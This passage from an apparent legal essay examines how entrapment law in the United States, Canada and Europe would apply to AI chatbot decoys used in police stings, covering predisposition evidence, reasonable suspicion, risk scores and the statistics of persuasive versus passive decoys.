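William Pickard was an orthodontist in Arkansas whose business ventures kept failing. He and Arnold Hollingsworth, a farmer and businessman, decided to become international financiers. They set up a company in the Virgin Islands, obtained two foreign banking licences and found no customers. When Pickard advertised one of the licences in *USA Today*, a customs agent attending a seminar on money laundering saw the advertisement and called him. Pickard eventually accepted $200,000 in cash that the agent said came from gun smuggling, and wired the money back minus his fees.

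In *U.S. v. Hollingsworth* (1994), the Seventh Circuit acquitted Pickard and Hollingsworth by six votes to five. Judge Posner agreed that both men were willing to commit the crime, but held that a predisposed defendant must also be in a position to commit it. His training, experience, occupation or contacts must make it likely that a real criminal would have drawn him into the crime if the government had not. Pickard and Hollingsworth had no useful contacts or expertise, and Posner thought no real criminal would have hired them.

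Posner used the example of a man who would happily print counterfeit money but has no idea how. Agents buy him a press, hire his staff and leave him only a button to push. Even the government's lawyer admitted that this man would have a strong entrapment defence. But a would-be smuggler who lacks only a boat is still in a position to offend, because he could easily get one elsewhere.

Posner's rule is easier to defend as policy than as a reading of *Jacobson*. The Supreme Court ruled for Jacobson because prosecutors had not proved he was willing before the letters began. Posner argued that Jacobson had never resisted, so the decision must have rested on something other than unwillingness, such as a Nebraska farmer's limited access to illegal images. McAdams (2007), in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth*, finds it hard to derive the rule from *Jacobson*, but supports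 it because a person's risk of offending depends on opportunities as well as preferences, so someone who would accept a crime that nobody will ever offer them poses little danger.

The dissenting judges feared that disorganised drug dealers would use the rule to escape conviction. McAdams replies that anyone who delivers drugs has shown they can get them, and that most offences in stings require no rare skill. The Ninth Circuit rejected the rule, partly because nobody can bribe an official without the official's cooperation. The Fifth Circuit left the question undecided because the defendant had not raised it in time.

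An AI decoy could make cases like Pickard's more common, because a language model can supply expertise as well as an offer. If the decoy explains step by step how to disguise payments, a suspect who follows the instructions has shown that he was willing to do it, but not that he was already able to. Prosecutors could answer that any other chatbot would have taught him the same thing. This would be a good answer if the instructions were as easy to obtain as the smuggler's boat, but contacts and trust among criminals are harder to get from a chatbot.

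### What a transcript can prove

*Jacobson* concerned letters, but its reasoning applies to any decoy that keeps a record of its conversations:

1. Everything a suspect writes to a decoy comes after contact with the decoy has begun.
2. That contact can make someone ready to commit an offence they were not ready to commit before.
3. A person whom the decoy has made ready may write the same words as a person who was ready all along.
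4. A transcript alone therefore cannot prove predisposition, so prosecutors need evidence that does not depend on the decoy.

The experiments on chatbot persuasion support the second step only for lawful acts and small lies. Mark Poehlman's emails suggest it can also hold for a serious crime, though one case does not show how often. Prosecutors can challenge the third step by pointing to parts of a transcript that only a predisposed person would be likely to produce, usually quick acceptance of the offer, expertise, and details the suspect volunteered.

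Ready acceptance, specialist knowledge and an admission of past offences can all be convincing evidence of predisposition, even at message 2. Suppose the first message from Kit, an AI decoy, offers Daniel a stolen bicycle for £150, and he replies, "Yes. Is the frame number filed off? I had to do the last two myself." One short offer is very unlikely to have made him this ready or taught him about frame numbers. This transcript alone would be good evidence of predisposition, so an argument that transcripts cannot provide such evidence by themselves goes too far. Daniel could be boasting about the last two bicycles, but he still accepted an ordinary offer at once.

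Prompt acceptance is much weaker evidence of predisposition at message 200 than at message 2, because "prompt" then describes only the time between the final offer and the answer. Suppose that 80% of predisposed people accept a plain offer at message 2, compared with 2% of everyone else. Acceptance is then 40 times as likely from a predisposed person. If 200 messages of friendship and encouragement raise those figures to 90% and 30%, it is only three times as likely. These numbers are invented, but the evidence weakens whenever the conversation raises acceptance by a larger factor among people who were not predisposed.

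A defendant's enthusiasm does not necessarily show that he was predisposed. According to *U.S. v. Evans*, a Seventh Circuit decision, a defendant can still have been entrapped if the entrapment worked so well that he became eager. The court added that second thoughts do not establish entrapment if the defendant was enthusiastic at the start. In both situations, the beginning of a conversation is better evidence of predisposition than the end.

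Expertise remains more reliable evidence of predisposition over a long conversation, provided the suspect did not learn it from the decoy. If Daniel uses a thieves' term for a type of lock at message 200, someone can search the transcript to see whether Kit used it first, but he may still have looked it up last week to impress Kit. Knowledge that takes practice or connections to acquire, such as the name of a shop that buys stolen frames, is harder to pick up in a few weeks.

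Details that a suspect volunteers are the most useful evidence of predisposition when they concern the past and police can check them. Mayfield told an undercover agent that he had robbed drug houses before, but he later said that he was bluffing and that the informant had coached him. One of Russell's associates also withdrew his claim to have been making methamphetamine for months. In Russell's case, though, the agent had seen the empty bottle and received a sample, so the case did not depend on the boast. A detailed plan for a future crime is weaker evidence, because a suspect can invent one during the conversation, especially if the decoy keeps asking what happens next.

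The number of messages is only a rough guide to whether the person was predisposed. If Daniel asks for stolen bicycles at message 3 and spends the next 197 arranging delivery, the length of the conversation does not weaken his early request as evidence. One threatening message from the decoy can also do more to induce an offence than a hundred messages about brakes.

Police can obtain the independent evidence after the sting. A search after the arrest might find stolen frames that Daniel bought a year earlier, or old messages to a genuine thief. Gibson cites an estimate that only about 9% of terrorism defendants since the attacks of 11 September 2001 posed a genuine threat. The estimate was based partly on whether defendants had made concrete plans or acquired weapons before the government contacted them. Such judgements are partly subjective, but a decoy cannot have prompted plans or supplied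 weapons that predate the contact.

### A wish that would have stayed a wish

Owen, the man who resents a local company and jokes about damaging its vans, is a good test of these ideas. The vans stand unguarded on a street he walks down every evening, and in six years he has never touched them. Suppose we know that he never would have without prompting. An AI persona in a neighbourhood group then writes to him, "I'm doing the tyres on Friday. Want to come?" He says yes immediately and turns up with a knife.

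AI decoys may be especially effective with people like Owen, since the chatbots in the petition experiments increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. Owen is also a harder case than Jacobson because he needed only a single plain invitation. In a second version, the persona spends three weeks agreeing with his complaints, telling him that the company deserves it and asking what he is going to do about it.

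| Test | One plain invitation | Three weeks of encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective, if predisposition means willingness | Not entrapped, because he agreed at once | Probably entrapped, unless prosecutors can prove he was willing beforehand |
| Subjective, if predisposition means likelihood of offending | Not predisposed, but most US federal appeals courts would find no inducement | Entrapped |
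| Objective | Not entrapped, because the persona only made an offer | Probably entrapped, because such pressure could also move people who were not ready to offend |
| Comparison of p0 and p1 | Manufactured | Manufactured |

Owen's six years of restraint carry different weight under the two versions of the subjective test. His answer to the invitation matters more than those years if willingness is enough, but if likelihood matters, the years are strong evidence in his favour, because he could have slashed a tyre on any evening. In *Mayfield*, the Seventh Circuit described predisposition as "chiefly probabilistic, not psychological", according to an extract published with *Hollingsworth*. Posner's requirement that the defendant be in a position to commit the crime does not automatically help Owen, since anyone can slash a tyre. But Owen had no one to go with him, so a court would need to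 ask whether a real vandal was likely to have invited him.

When a person is invited only once, comparing p0 and p1 gives a different answer from the law in most places. The two answers are compatible, since it is reasonable to hold Owen responsible for the tyres and still deny that he was a vandal before the police invited him.

In the second version, the persona supplied weeks of encouragement as well as an opportunity. Owen's old jokes would probably be the prosecution's best evidence of predisposition. Under *Jacobson*, they should not be enough, because they show a wish that he did not act on for six years. McAdams's earlier argument that punishing occasional offenders prevents real crimes does not apply to Owen either, since he would have committed none.

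### Choosing people from their posts

An operator might find Owen by using software to search for people who express hostility to the company. A profile built from his posts would have one clear advantage over a transcript, because he wrote the posts years before the persona's first message and the persona could not have influenced them.

The bookshop's mailing list served as a simple profile in Jacobson's case. It correctly identified him as a buyer of certain magazines, but the U.S. Supreme Court still found that the purchase proved little about his readiness to commit a crime. Most posts that suggest an interest, a grievance or a political view should carry no more weight. A post offering stolen phones for sale is different, because the person is already trying to commit the offence. Posts such as "someone should do those vans" fall in between, because they are closer to the crime than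 a general complaint but may still be only talk.

Profiles can also help show whether someone is in a position to offend. A public page might show that a man works in a port and has friends who have been to prison for smuggling. This is evidence that he has the opportunity to smuggle, not that he is willing to, and an honest colleague with the same friends would have the same opportunity.

A numerical score can make weak evidence from someone's posts look stronger than it is. Suppose software gives Owen an 85% "risk of vandalism". If its developers trained it on people who had accepted invitations from earlier decoys, the score may estimate how likely he is to accept one too. That probability is p1, while predisposition in the probabilistic sense concerns p0. The software could predict the results of stings very accurately by finding people who are easy to persuade, and each arrest would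 seem to confirm that they were already dangerous.

To estimate p0, the developers would need to know who committed vandalism without meeting a decoy. Police records would give them some examples but would miss vandals who were never caught. Even a well-tested score would describe people who resemble Owen, and jurors would still need to know which of his posts had produced it. Justice Stewart's complaint in *Russell* about agents presenting their own suspicions as proof applies here too, especially if jurors mistake a percentage for a measurement of Owen himself.

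The profile also loses its main advantage if the operator's personas were active before they wrote to him. They might have spent months posting complaints about the company in a group he reads, and he might have repeated some of them. His posts would then come before the first private message but after the operator had begun to influence him. In Jacobson, the government's letters contained no criminal offer for two years, but the majority still counted the government's influence from the first letter.

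## Who may be approached, and on what suspicion

Courts assess a person's predisposition after a decoy has tested them. In some countries, courts also ask whether police had a good reason to test that person at all. Virtue testing means offering people an opportunity to offend without any prior ground for suspecting them. Police would be virtue testing if Kit, the AI persona on the bicycle website, offered a stolen bicycle to every tenth user.

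Most users would decline, and Kit need not pressure them. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ramelson* (2022) still gives several reasons for forbidding such tests. People expect police to respect their privacy, and not to test the public's honesty at random, create crimes or waste public money. Even a user who turns Kit down has unknowingly had a private conversation with the state.

In *Policing Entrapment*, Chiao adds an argument from equality. Many ordinary people would commit some offence if the right temptation came at a bad moment, so whoever controls the temptations can decide which of them become criminals. Chiao borrows an example from McAdams in which one person in 1,000 would offend unprompted, and a sting also catches 5% of the others. Testing all 1,000 would catch that one person and about 50 who would not otherwise have offended.

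### A person or a place

*R. v. Mack* (1988) gave Canadian police two grounds for offering someone an opportunity to commit an offence. They may reasonably suspect that the person is already engaged in crime, or they may be conducting a "bona fide inquiry", a genuine investigation of a place where they reasonably suspect that crime is occurring. Without either ground, the offer is entrapment even if the person accepts it at once.

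Reasonable suspicion requires specific, checkable facts that point to a person or place being involved in crime. The facts need only show a reasonable possibility of crime, not a probability. An officer's experience can help interpret them, but a hunch is not enough.

*Forecasting Crime* (Zaia, 2020) recounts an example from *Mack*. If police receive several complaints of theft at a bus terminal, they may leave a handbag there and arrest whoever takes it. Leaving the same handbag in a terminal with no history of theft would be virtue testing, although the bag would be just as tempting.

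In *R. v. Barnes* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police who reasonably suspected drug dealing across a six-block area could offer to buy drugs from anyone associated with it. An undercover officer had approached Barnes in a pedestrian area of Vancouver because he and his friend looked like people who might sell drugs, and Barnes agreed to sell the officer some hashish. The officer had only a hunch about Barnes, but the court allowed the offer because police reasonably suspected dealing in the area.

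The rule in *Barnes* limits where police may go, but gives them wide discretion over whom to approach once they are there. Justice McLachlin, dissenting, objected that people should be able to go about their daily lives without risking being subjected to covert police tactics.

### Two phone calls

Canadian courts first applied these rules to remote communication in cases about dealers who took orders by phone. Toronto police had received tips of unknown reliability about two phone numbers, and undercover officers called both. On one call, Javid Ahmad did not deny using the name in the tip. When the officer said, "You can help me out?", Ahmad replied, "What do you need?" The officer asked for drugs only after that reply. On the other call, Landon Williams confirmed his name, but the officer asked for cocaine before Williams had said anything to suggest that he sold it.

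In *R. v. Ahmad* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld Ahmad's conviction but found, by five votes to four, that police had entrapped Williams. The majority held that a phone number can count as a place, but that an unverified tip about it does not amount to reasonable suspicion. Officers may strengthen the tip during the call, but they must do so before offering an opportunity to commit the offence. In a drug case, they have offered that opportunity once the target could commit the offence by answering "yes". Ahmad's reply supported the claim that he was a dealer before police reached that point, but Williams had confirmed only a name.

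The dissenting judges thought both officers had done what the public would expect of them, and compared the majority's close reading of each call to dancing on the head of a pin. They would have required a genuine law enforcement purpose, a factual basis beyond a hunch and a tightly limited location, and they found that both calls met these requirements.

One man's conviction stood and the other's did not, which does seem odd when both were willing to sell. But if police need grounds before they tempt someone, the order in which things were said has to matter. Otherwise, police could justify any offer by the fact that it was accepted.

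### An advertising site

Between 2014 and 2017, police in York Region, near Toronto, placed advertisements in the escort section of the classifieds site Backpage. The advertisements gave an age of 18, the lowest the site allowed, but their wording suggested someone younger. An officer agreed to a sale by text message and only then said that the supposed sex worker was under 18. Police arrested everyone who still came to the hotel room, 104 men in 20 days of operation.

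According to Gorman, the Supreme Court of Canada decided Corey Ramelson's appeal and three others about online stings on the same day. A lower-court judge had found that police entrapped Ramelson, because the website they used was too broad a place and most activity, even in its escort section, did not involve minors.

The Supreme Court used six factors from *Ahmad* to decide whether police had defined the place narrowly enough. The factors are guides, and none is decisive on its own.

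| Factor | How it applied in *Ramelson* |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of the crime | Arranging to buy sex from a minor is very serious |
| Time of day, and number of activities and people affected | Replies were "overwhelming", but police kept no count |
| Profiling, stereotyping or reliance on vulnerabilities in choosing the place | Played no part in the court's reasoning |
| Level of privacy expected | Texts revealed intimate preferences, though the court gave this limited weight |
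| Importance of the space to free expression | Low, though police could also discourage lawful conversations |
| Less intrusive ways to investigate | Earlier efforts had depended on sex workers who were often reluctant to help |

The Supreme Court of Canada also told judges to consider how an online space works, since its boundaries are a poor guide to how many people police can reach through it. In this case, it defined the place as the type of advertisement in Backpage's escort section that emphasised extreme youth, rather than the whole section or site. Police had evidence about those advertisements from a two-week investigation in 2013, in which they identified 31 sex workers on the local page who appeared to be minors, nine of whom were. The court unanimously held that there was no entrapment.

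This place is unusual because the police advertisements did not exist until officers wrote them. The court accepted them because they imitated advertisements that had already aroused suspicion, and because users had to open a police advertisement and send a text before they met the decoy. The requirement would barely limit the police if they could define a place by any advertisement they chose to write, so the limit depends on the evidence about earlier, genuine advertisements.

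Even under this rule, the operation reached people who were unlikely to offend. The inspector who designed it knew that some men who replied would be looking only for adults, and most people who replied apparently left as soon as they learned the age. The court acknowledged that the police may have manufactured some offences among men who were indifferent to age but had not been looking for a minor. It still considered these men legitimate targets, because going ahead after learning the age is a crime, whatever they were looking for at first.

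The decoy's role also affects how many people can accept its offer. In *Barnes*, the officer was buying, so only people with access to drugs could commit the offence. The York police were selling to people who already wanted a sexual transaction. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised that this made the police more likely to catch people who would not have offended on their own. The same problem arises when Kit sells stolen bicycles, since anyone with £150 can buy one.

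Police may offer a chance to commit a different crime from the one they suspect, but the crime offered must be rationally connected and proportionate to the suspected one. The York police had evidence of buyers seeking people under 18, but they posed as 14-year-olds, which exposed the men to a more serious charge. The court accepted this because the offences were similar and their minimum sentences differed by only six months. On the same principle, evidence that people trade stolen bicycles on a website would not entitle Kit to offer them guns.

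### The United States and Europe

American federal law has no equivalent rule. Chiao contrasts Canada's requirement with the federal focus on whether the defendant was predisposed. A panel of the federal appeals court that covers Nebraska threw out the conviction of Keith Jacobson, the farmer who received government letters for more than two years, because the government had lacked reasonable suspicion when it targeted him. The full court reinstated the conviction, holding that the Constitution required no such suspicion. The U.S. Supreme Court later ruled for Jacobson, but on the issue of predisposition.

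A federal agency could have an AI decoy make plain offers to strangers, although its internal rules may be stricter. The Attorney General's guidelines for FBI undercover operations call for either some prior sign that the target is involved in similar crime or an opportunity designed to attract people predisposed to it. Defendants generally cannot get a case dismissed merely because agents broke these guidelines.

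The European Court of Human Rights looks for objective suspicion that the person was already involved in crime or predisposed to it. A criminal record alone is not enough. The court also expects a clear procedure for authorising the operation and proper supervision, preferably by a judge, although supervision by a prosecutor can be adequate.

Supervision can protect people who never go to trial. Someone who refuses Kit's offer, for example, will probably never learn that Kit was a decoy, and will have no trial at which to complain. Chiao argues that courts should push Parliament to regulate undercover policing in advance, instead of leaving judges to review it only after someone claims entrapment.

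### How agents chose targets for stash-house stings

The sting that caught Leslie Mayfield was one of many in which the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) invited people to rob a drug "stash house" that did not exist. An informant typically suggested someone who might be interested. An undercover agent then posed as a courier with a grudge against his employers, described the drugs in the house and asked the target to assemble a crew. Many of the people prosecutors later charged had therefore come to the ATF's attention through an informant or another target.

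In Chicago, 43 defendants in 12 cases argued that agents had selected people by race. Nine federal judges heard the evidence together in December 2017. Jeffrey Fagan, a Columbia University professor who testified for the defence, had studied 94 people charged after such stings between 2006 and 2013. Of these, 74 were Black, 12 were Hispanic and eight were white. Fagan compared them with people in the region whose criminal records would have met the agency's criteria, and concluded that race-blind selection was very unlikely to have produced these figures.

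The government's main reply was that Fagan had compared the defendants with the wrong people. A conviction for a violent or drug offence does not mean that someone would be willing and able to rob armed traffickers. Prosecutors also pointed out that agents had not chosen every crew member.

In March 2018, Chief Judge Rubén Castillo declined to dismiss the charges in the cases before him. He held that the defendants had not met the demanding legal standard of proving that agents had treated comparable people of another race differently. But he strongly criticised the stings and urged the government to stop using them. Prosecutors later offered many of the defendants plea deals that dropped the charges with the longest mandatory sentences.

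The crews are a problem for Fagan's analysis because if one target recruits four friends of the same race, the figures contain five defendants but only one choice by the agency. Recruitment still doesn't explain the choice of the first target, and the racial imbalance is large enough to need an explanation. The most useful evidence would have been a list of everyone informants and agents considered, with the reason for choosing or rejecting each person. Software that selects targets could produce such a list automatically, if its operator were required to keep one.

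### Offences that leave few traces

A rule requiring suspicion before an approach could protect the offenders who are best at hiding. Neither party to a bribe has much reason to report it, and an exploited child may be too frightened to tell anyone. The York inspector said in *Ramelson* that "unless you really look for it, you're not going to find it". Requiring evidence before a search can therefore seem circular.

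The rule requires much less evidence than a conviction does, and evidence about a place can be enough. The York police had no names of buyers, but they had found minors through a particular type of advertisement. Relying on a place works less well for offences without a common meeting place. If a planning official takes bribes in private meetings, there may be no advertisement or forum to investigate, and the first sign may be a vague rumour.

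Another objection is that random testing can be fairer than suspicion. Choosing users by lottery would not favour any race, whereas suspicion often comes from informants and police records, which reflect where police have looked before. This is a good argument against trusting an officer's choice merely because the officer can give a reason, but a weaker one for testing everyone, since tempting people with equal probability would still create offences.

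Random tests are easier to justify when people know about them and have accepted them as part of a job. Many authorities send young volunteers into shops to check whether staff will sell them alcohol. The shopkeeper has chosen a regulated trade and can expect inspections, but someone who joins a bicycle website has not agreed to anything similar.

The case for requiring suspicion is stronger for AI decoys than for human officers. Where the law does not restrict virtue testing, in which police tempt people they have no reason to suspect, officers' limited time has restricted how many people they can test. AI decoys remove that limit.

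### A decoy with 100,000 conversations

Suppose police hear that thieves use a large chat platform and want Kit to open conversations with 100,000 of its users. In Canada, the platform as a whole would almost certainly be too broad a place. The Supreme Court of Canada said in *Ahmad* that entire websites and social media platforms will "rarely, if ever" be specific enough. *Ramelson* leaves room for sites where crime is pervasive, and refers to a case about fentanyl sales on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach. Crime is not pervasive in that way on a general chat platform.

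A single channel could qualify as a place under suspicion if its members offered stolen bicycles there every day, but a cycling club's channel on the same platform would not, even if a few of its members were thieves. Police might not need to define a place when people advertise an offence themselves. LURE, the chatbot that asked Telegram sellers for their prices, mostly approached accounts whose own messages gave a reason to contact them.

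How Kit behaves in the channel should matter too. If Kit posts an advertisement modelled on genuine ones and waits, it will deal only with people who respond, as on Backpage. If it sends a private offer to every member, it will also reach people who joined by accident or to look for their own stolen bicycle. *Barnes* suggests that police may approach anyone in the area, but the court assumed an officer who could speak to only one person at a time. The number of people affected would weigh heavily against mass messaging.

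Kit might get around the rule by delaying its offer. Zaia notes that Canadian police may talk at length with someone they do not reasonably suspect, as long as they do not offer an opportunity to offend. Kit could therefore chat to all 100,000 users about bicycles and make its offer only to those who said something suspicious. Because *Ahmad* allows police to form suspicion during a conversation, this might satisfy the current rule.

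It would still be bad for privacy, since police would collect private messages from 100,000 people to find a few suspects. Kit's questions could also create the grounds for its offer. If Kit asks a user whether he would ever buy a bicycle without papers and he answers "maybe, how cheap?", he has said something suspicious, but only because Kit raised the subject.

A British Columbia civil liberties group urged the Supreme Court to adopt a stricter approach. BCCLA (2021) argued that police should sometimes need suspicion before entering an online forum with an illicit persona, because entering can itself invite others to offend. In *Ramelson*, the court found that the opportunity to offend came later, when the officer revealed the persona's age. BCCLA's argument is persuasive if Kit's profile advertises cheap bicycles with no questions asked, but less so if Kit looks like any other cyclist,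 because its presence then invites nobody to do anything illegal.

If Kit marked 2% of its 100,000 conversations as suspicious, an officer would have to read 2,000 conversations to approve Kit's offers. The operator might prefer to let Kit make the offers automatically. But under *Ahmad*, suspicion must rest on information that police already have when they offer the opportunity. It is unclear whether police have information that is only in a log no officer has read.

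Some groups need more protection than others. The Supreme Court of Canada said that precision matters particularly where important rights are at stake and in spaces that racial, religious or sexual minorities use. Chiao doubts that random tests for terrorism at a mosque or political meeting could avoid catching people who would not otherwise have offended. The same doubt applies to an Overwatch persona that befriends college protesters.

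### Whether a risk score is suspicion

Police could also let software decide whom Kit should approach. Zaia considers whether the software's predictions could give police reasonable suspicion in Canada, and warns that "virtual" suspicions might let them get around entrapment law. The answer depends partly on whether the predictions are about a place or a person.

A forecast about a place is closer to what courts already accept. Vancouver police have used software to predict property crime within about 100 metres, with a reported accuracy of more than 80%. Zaia thinks the judge who wrote *Mack* would probably have allowed police to rely on such forecasts if the data were reliable. Police with more precise tools should then have to limit their investigations to smaller areas, so six blocks might be too large. But a forecast of thefts would justify leaving a bait bicycle on the street much more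 readily than offering stolen bicycles to residents.

Scores for individuals are harder to justify, although Canadian courts accept profiles of several innocent-looking facts. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), police noticed an airline passenger who bought a one-way ticket with cash shortly before an overnight flight and checked a single bag. The Supreme Court of Canada held that these and similar facts gave the police reasonable suspicion to have a dog sniff the bag. But the court could examine each fact and ask whether together they pointed to drug smuggling.

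A judge cannot assess whether a risk score justifies suspicion unless police disclose the facts behind it. Zaia expects disputes over disclosure, because companies often treat their formulas as trade secrets and police may not want to reveal how they find suspects. Secrecy would hurt defendants most, since in Canada they must prove entrapment.

Police data can also make a score look more accurate than it is. If officers have searched one neighbourhood more than others, its residents will have more recorded offences, and software trained on those records will send officers back there. The new arrests then appear to confirm the prediction. The records can also contain errors. Zaia cites research showing that Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012.

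Zaia sensibly proposes that officers use their own judgement and investigate further before acting on a prediction, and that an independent body check the tools. But he is too optimistic in suggesting that accurate predictions, precise investigations and steps to minimise risk would remove any need to worry about random virtue testing.

Suppose 100 of a platform's 100,000 users trade in stolen bicycles, and software picks out 1,000 users, of whom 30 are traders. That is 30 times better than picking at random, but 970 of the people picked are not traders. Canadian courts have not said whether a 3% chance is a "reasonable possibility" of crime. A chance that low should at most lead an officer to look for something more specific, such as a user's advertisement for a bicycle with its frame number filed off, before Kit offers anything.

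## What a sting's results prove about the people it catches

Police usually announce the result of a sting as a number of arrests, such as the 104 men arrested in York Region. That number goes up when a decoy finds more people who were already offending, but also when the decoy induces more offences, and the total does not show which happened.

McAdams argues that police have little incentive to care whether the people a sting catches would have offended anyway. Departments often judge detectives by their clearance rate, the share of reported crimes they solve with an arrest. A sting usually begins without a reported crime, but officers still get credit for the arrests. McAdams imagines one operation that makes ordinary offers and produces one arrest a day, and another that makes extremely attractive offers and produces twenty. Police will prefer the second, although nineteen of those twenty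 people were probably unlikely to offend otherwise. Colquitt adds that police can benefit without a prosecution, for example when a suspect forfeits property instead of facing charges.

### People who offend only under some conditions

McAdams rejects a simple division between "true offenders", who commit a kind of offence outside stings, and "false offenders", who commit it only in a sting, because many people belong in neither group. He calls these people probabilistic offenders. An example is a man who is offered stolen goods once in five years.

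In McAdams's model, a person commits a crime when b > d × s + c, where b is the benefit, d is the chance of detection, s is the penalty, including any shame, and c covers all other downsides. These values can change from week to week. A clerk who would normally never touch his employer's money might take some if he stumbles on the access codes to the employer's bank account, or in a month when he cannot pay his rent. Such moments are rare, so luck is part of the reason many people obey the law.

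A sting can remove that luck, especially if the decoy repeats its offer. McAdams describes an official who has a 0.1% chance each year of receiving a very large bribe offer, would accept it one time in five, and would refuse anything smaller. The official's chance of taking a bribe in a given year is therefore 0.02%. If police make that offer five times, the chance that the official accepts at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Each offer is no larger than one a genuine briber might make.

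The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the previous ones, as if the official's mood and finances changed completely between offers. If four refusals show that the official is honest, a fifth offer is much less likely to work. But an AI decoy could make the assumption more accurate by waiting months and returning whenever the target's posts mention a divorce or an unpaid bill.

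### Two decoys and 10,000 people

An invented example shows how persuasion changes what a sting's results mean. Police approach 10,000 people, of whom 100 are active offenders, meaning they already commit this kind of offence. A passive decoy makes one plain offer and accepts a refusal. A persuasive decoy makes the same offer to a comparable 10,000 people and tries to talk them into accepting.

| | Passive decoy | Persuasive decoy |
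|---|---|---|
| Take-up rate among the 100 active offenders | 60% | 80% |
| Take-up rate among the other 9,900 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Active offenders reported | 60 | 80 |
| Other people reported | About 20 | About 515 |
| Active offenders as a share of all reports | 75% | 13% |

Judged by arrests, the persuasive decoy is more than seven times as productive, with about 595 reports compared with 80. Only 20 of the roughly 515 additional reports, or about 4%, are of active offenders. The other 495 or so are of people who were not offending.

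Some of the 515 may be probabilistic offenders who would have committed a crime later. If each had a 1% chance of offending in the following year, locking up all 515 would prevent about five offences.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the take-up rate among active offenders divided by the take-up rate among everyone else. Before anyone talks to a decoy, the odds that a given person is an active offender are 1 to 99. Acceptance multiplies those odds by the ratio. For the passive decoy, the ratio is 60 ÷ 0.2, or 300, so the odds become 300 to 99, or about 75%. For the persuasive decoy, it is 80 ÷ 5.2, or about 15, so the odds become about 15 to 99, or 13%.

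Persuasion weakens the evidence mainly by leading more people who were not offending to accept. Active offenders already accept a plain offer more than half the time, so their rate cannot double. The rate for everyone else starts so low that a 26-fold rise brings it to only 5.2%. Allen, Luttrell and Kreeger (1999) argue that virtually anyone will commit an offence if the potential benefit sufficiently outweighs the potential harm. A decoy that could tempt everyone would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so active offenders would make up 1% of the people it reported, the same share as among the people it approached.

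### What prior suspicion adds

Now suppose that police use the persuasive decoy only on people they already have good evidence against, and that 30% of these people are active offenders. The odds before the approach are 30 to 70. A likelihood ratio of about 15 raises them to about 6.6 to 1, so about 87% of the people the decoy reports are active offenders, which restores most of the accuracy lost through persuasion.

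Weak suspicion helps much less. If only 3% of the people chosen by software were active offenders, as in the earlier example of traders in stolen bicycles, about 32% of those caught by the persuasive decoy would be active offenders. In McAdams's example of one offender in 1,000, raising the share of offenders among the targets fiftyfold, to 5%, would still mean that barely more than half of those caught were offenders.

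The 87% also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that inactive people under suspicion give in no more easily than other inactive people. Police might suspect people for expressing a grievance or sympathy for a cause. People like Owen, who jokes about damaging a company's vans, may be unusually easy to mobilise even if they have never committed an offence. If the take-up rate among suspected but inactive people were 20% instead of 5.2%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 4, and only 63% of the reports would name active offenders. Suspicion based on past acts, such as advertising stolen goods, is less likely to cause this problem than suspicion based on opinions.

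### Figures that nobody has measured

The example needs the share of active offenders among the people approached, their take-up rate, and everyone else's take-up rate. Nobody has measured all three for a real AI decoy. McAdams says we never really know the false positive rate, meaning the take-up rate among people who do not otherwise offend. The invented gap of 5 percentage points between the decoys is smaller than the effects researchers measured on petition signing, but nobody knows whether it is realistic for theft, and it is probably far too large for a bombing.

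An operator could learn much more by counting how many people its decoy approached and how many accepted than by counting arrests, but it still could not tell how many of those who accepted were active offenders. In the example, 80 of the 10,000 people accepted the passive decoy's offer, a take-up rate of 0.8%. The operator would get the same result if there were no active offenders in the population and 0.8% of ordinary people accepted.

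To tell these possibilities apart, the operator needs evidence about each person that does not come from the decoy, such as stolen goods the person bought before the decoy's first message. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a careful offender may have sold everything. Testing the decoy on volunteers before use could help estimate how ordinary people respond, but few active offenders would volunteer.

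### Whether a low yield is wasteful or unfair

McAdams does not think prosecutors should have to prove that each person caught in a sting offends elsewhere. He compares stings to laws against having an open container of alcohol in a car. A sober driver whose passenger is holding a beer endangers nobody, but many American states punish the driver anyway, because open containers are easier to prove than drunk driving and often go with it. Similarly, a sting may be worthwhile if enough of the people it catches offend elsewhere, even if some do not.

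McAdams would therefore have courts judge the whole operation by its share of active offenders. They would block convictions that come from tactics likely to catch mostly low-risk people, regardless of how likely an individual defendant was to offend elsewhere. In the invented example, courts might allow every prosecution from the passive decoy and block every prosecution from the persuasive one, including those of the 80 active offenders it caught.

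Chiao accepts McAdams's account of probabilistic offenders but sees unfairness where McAdams mainly sees waste. Someone who was very unlikely to offend loses years to prison while the public gains only a tiny reduction in crime, and Chiao finds it hard to see how that person could regard this as fair. Chiao also worries about the arbitrary power of officials who control temptation. Both concerns lead Chiao to defend entrapment law on egalitarian grounds, as a limit on whom the state may single out for punishment.

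McAdams doubts that fairness can justify an entrapment defence under existing criminal law. People already face unequal temptation, since a poor teenager may often get invitations to sell drugs that a rich one never gets. The law also tolerates highly selective enforcement. McAdams cites a case in which the U.S. Supreme Court let the government prosecute 17 of an estimated 674,000 people who had failed to register for the draft.

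The draft case is a poor match for a sting, because the 17 had broken the law before prosecutors chose them. With a persuasive decoy, officials can choose a person first and then induce the offence. McAdams concedes that arbitrary enforcement is more dangerous when the government does not have to wait for someone to offend. His objection is therefore stronger against a general right to equal temptation than against Chiao's concern about deliberate selection.

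Chiao would allow some stings that catch people who would not otherwise have offended. In Chiao's example, 250 of 1,000 targets would offend anyway, and a sting might catch all of them along with about 50 others. (The second figure should be nearer 38, since Chiao assumes that the sting tempts 5% of the 750 non-offenders.) Chiao leaves open whether this trade-off is acceptable, and suggests that the answer depends on the context.

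### Terrorism stings

Terrorism investigations rely heavily on undercover work. Chiao cites a Fordham University count that found informants or undercover agents in 59% of American cases involving the Islamic State group. For *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015), Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk built a database of 580 terrorism prosecutions and checked the 317 that involved an informant for twenty possible signs of entrapment. Cases involving specific attack plots had significantly more of these signs than other cases.

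The same research estimated that about 9% of defendants in jihadi cases posed a genuine threat, which Gibson puts at 31 defendants. In jihadi cases with an informant, the figure was 5%.

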